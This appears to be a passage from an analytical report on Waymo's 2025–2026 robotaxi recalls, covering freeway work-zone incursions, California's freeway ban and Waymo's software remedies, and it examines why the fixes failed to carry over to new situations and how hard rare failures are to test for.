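The Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. The Bay Area cars entered from an adjacent lane, through gaps between the cones. Waymo said these cars had failed to recognise the work zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It did not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

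A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. The merge may help explain the mistake. A closed lane has little traffic, so a planner that gives too much weight to avoiding nearby cars could score it as the safest option, even though construction workers may be there.

Waymo's June remedy included new software that was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also identified more planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

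Even so, the cars drove into closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the new recall papers for the autumn figure of 11 incidents in 40 days. The spring figure was 13 in 38 days. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Rivers mentions no incidents between late June and October. The remedy may have worked for three months, or Waymo may have started its count in October.

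### California's order

The California DMV based its ban on two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Rivers reported that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Potter wrote in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

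A department spokesperson called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and linked the November cases to those of 18 May, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department found the hazard remained despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

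Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the Highway 101 incident. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The absence of collisions matters, but 24 incidents in seven months are hard to call isolated.

The pause affected all five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued. In June, Waymo's cars started returning to freeways nine days after the company began installing the remedy. This time, Waymo must first show California that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timetable for that.

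The condition about emergency vehicles could matter beyond freeways. If the DMV asks for measured results, it could use the same approach to judge how Waymos respond to fire engines and ambulances on city streets, where most of the blockages have happened.

### Hand signals, dark traffic lights and fire stations

On the day it filed the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another about intersections where a person directs traffic. Before the collision that led up to this recall, a Waymo had obeyed an officer, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car had apparently read the signal correctly but, unlike a human driver, no longer treated it as in force once it lost sight of the officer.

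Waymo finished the update on 6 November, the same day that one of its cars tried to pass the patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers there were signaling with moving vehicles instead of their hands, which is a different task for the car. The update may also do little at Sixth and Guadalupe streets in Austin, where cars failed to go when crews waved them on. The update is too recent for anyone to judge how well it works at intersections.

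After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it was giving its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark traffic lights more decisively. This change, along with the triage and extra staff Waymo told city supervisors about, addresses the main cause of the backlog. But the changes have had no obvious public test, because no comparable power cut seems to have hit the fleet since, and the Fourth of July jam had a different cause.

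Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, which concern school buses, floods, freeway work zones, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with objects such as gates, chains and utility poles. The two from November bring the total to at least eight. None is about a car that blocked an ambulance, drove over a hose or stood in front of a fire station.

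The recall system partly explains this. Companies have to describe the safety risk on the recall form in terms of "crash, fire, death, injury". For school buses, Waymo wrote that driving past one may increase the risk of a collision. When a car stops in front of an ambulance, the company has no similarly obvious risk to enter. Waymo may well have changed how its cars behave around fire stations, but it can make such changes in an ordinary software release without telling the public.

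### Which kind of change is most common?

The table sorts the documented changes. A dash means that the public accounts describe no change of that kind.

| Problem | New driving behaviour | Restriction | Human help | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, November 2025 | Stay stopped even if the bus seems to need the space | Waymo refused one | – | Most incidents that NHTSA counted came after the fix |
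| Dark traffic lights, from December 2025 | Cross more decisively during an outage | – | Triage and more staff | No comparable test |
| Emergencies in Austin, from March 2026 | – | Larger closures for major events | – | No published response times |
| Phoenix work zones, April 2026 | – | Freeway limits until Waymo had better measures for closures | – | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May |
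| Floods, April 2026 | Final remedy still in development when Waymo filed | Limits based on weather and maps | – | Cars met floodwater in Atlanta a month later |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | Recognise zones, rank them higher and slow down | Five weeks off freeways | Remote assistants can do more | Eleven more incidents in the autumn |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Respond better to people directing traffic | – | – | Too early to judge |
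| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Still in development | No freeway rides | – | Depends on the remedy |

Companies restricted their cars in five of the eight cases, changed driving behaviour in four and improved human help in two. Driving changes may actually be more common than restrictions, because companies often make them without announcing them. But Waymo uses restrictions when it needs an immediate result, since a car that is kept off freeways, for example, cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

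The flood recall is the clearest example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report in May (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA told Waymo to add a description of the remedy to the report.

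Two weeks after that filing, flash floods in Atlanta caught several Waymos, one of which had to be recovered, and the company paused its service there, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A restriction works only if the company knows where the danger will be. Restrictions also make the service worse. Avoiding freeways, for example, can lengthen rides, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

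Restricting where robotaxis drive can only partly help emergency crews. An operator can keep its cars off the streets around a fire once dispatchers report it, and can keep them from waiting outside fire stations at any time. But an ambulance may take any street to a call, so a robotaxi carrying passengers in the same city will sometimes meet one. Then the car has to drive better, or someone has to move it quickly.

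### Why fixes do not carry over

The simplest reason a change falls short is that engineers fix the situation they have seen. After its cars drove past a ramp sign into a closed freeway in Phoenix, Waymo worked on how they responded to freeway closures. Its Bay Area cars then entered closed lanes through cones. A person who learns that a road is closed understands that every way into it is closed, but Waymo's system evidently did not generalize that broadly.

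Several of the faults also involved priorities, which are hard to correct one at a time. Waymo's cars ranked clearing the way for a bus above waiting for it, and dealing with other freeway hazards above staying out of work zones. On the flooded road, the system detected the water but the car only slowed. Waymo could raise the priority of the neglected duty in each case, but every such change affects what the car does when that duty conflicts with others, including some it handled well before. For example, an engineer who makes cars more reluctant to enter coned-off lanes would need to check that they still enter them when a firefighter waves them through.

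An unrelated update can also undo behaviour that used to work. Waymo's feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles existed before August 2025, but it caused the school bus problem only after the company changed its prediction software. This gives some support to Mary Ellen Carroll's complaint that the cars in San Francisco had regressed after improving, though it does not show that Waymos got worse around fire crews.

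Rare failures are difficult to test for, too. If a car fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n encounters without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Waymo said in May that its cars went through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, so it could record 3,000 such encounters within hours.

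But the formula assumes that the encounters are independent, and these were not. The 13 spring incidents happened on three dates, and three cars entered the same closure on 5 November. One confusing closure can cause the same error in every Waymo that passes, because they run much the same software. Three thousand passes without an incident through 30 closures are therefore much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The problem is worse for emergency scenes, because there are fewer of them and each has a different arrangement of hoses, vehicles and people.

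### What the companies keep to themselves

Waymo's filings give some counts of failures but none of encounters, so outsiders cannot compare failure rates before and after a fix. For school buses, the company reported "successful validation" of the fix without describing the tests. For freeways, it promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" in the first version of its June filing. In the amended version, it explained what these were meant to do, but not how well they performed before the cars returned to freeways.

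Other operators have published even less about changes of this kind. They may have had fewer problems, met fewer emergencies because their fleets are smaller, or never been made to explain. Waymo has filed many recalls partly because it is large and willing to file them, so ranking companies by their number of recalls would be a mistake.

Waymo has fair reasons to withhold some details. A competitor could learn from its test methods, and a person who wanted to stop or divert a robotaxi could exploit a precise description of its weaknesses. Neither reason applies strongly to a monthly table of how many school buses, work zones and emergency vehicles the cars met and how many they handled badly.

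### Do fleet-wide updates help?

These failures can obscure an advantage Waymo has over human drivers. It can use what it learns from one car to update all of them, whereas one person learning not to pass a school bus doesn't teach other drivers. Waymo owns its fleet, so it doesn't have to wait for owners to visit a dealer, as makers of ordinary cars often do. Installing the school bus fix took 12 days, and the June freeway software took 13.

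A company can update thousands of cars in a fortnight, but it first has to work out what to change. The school bus fix reached the last car 56 days after the first known incident, and the freeway remedy did so 79 days after the first entry in Phoenix. Noticing a pattern, finding the cause and preparing a remedy took most of that time. Both problems then came back in some form.

Software updates spread mistakes as efficiently as improvements. The August 2025 release put the same fault in a fleet of about 3,000 cars, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers only the people on one route. Waymo releases software in stages, which should limit the damage, but the early stages did not reveal this fault. Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, before the first incident it knows of.

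On this record, fleet-wide updates work well for correcting a narrow fault once engineers understand it. They seem less effective against a general weakness, such as misjudging when to move and when to stay put. Waymo could make the updates more reliable by replaying its recorded encounters with school buses, officers and fire engines in simulation before each release, including those its cars handled well. It may already do much of this, but if so, it has not explained how the school bus fault got through.
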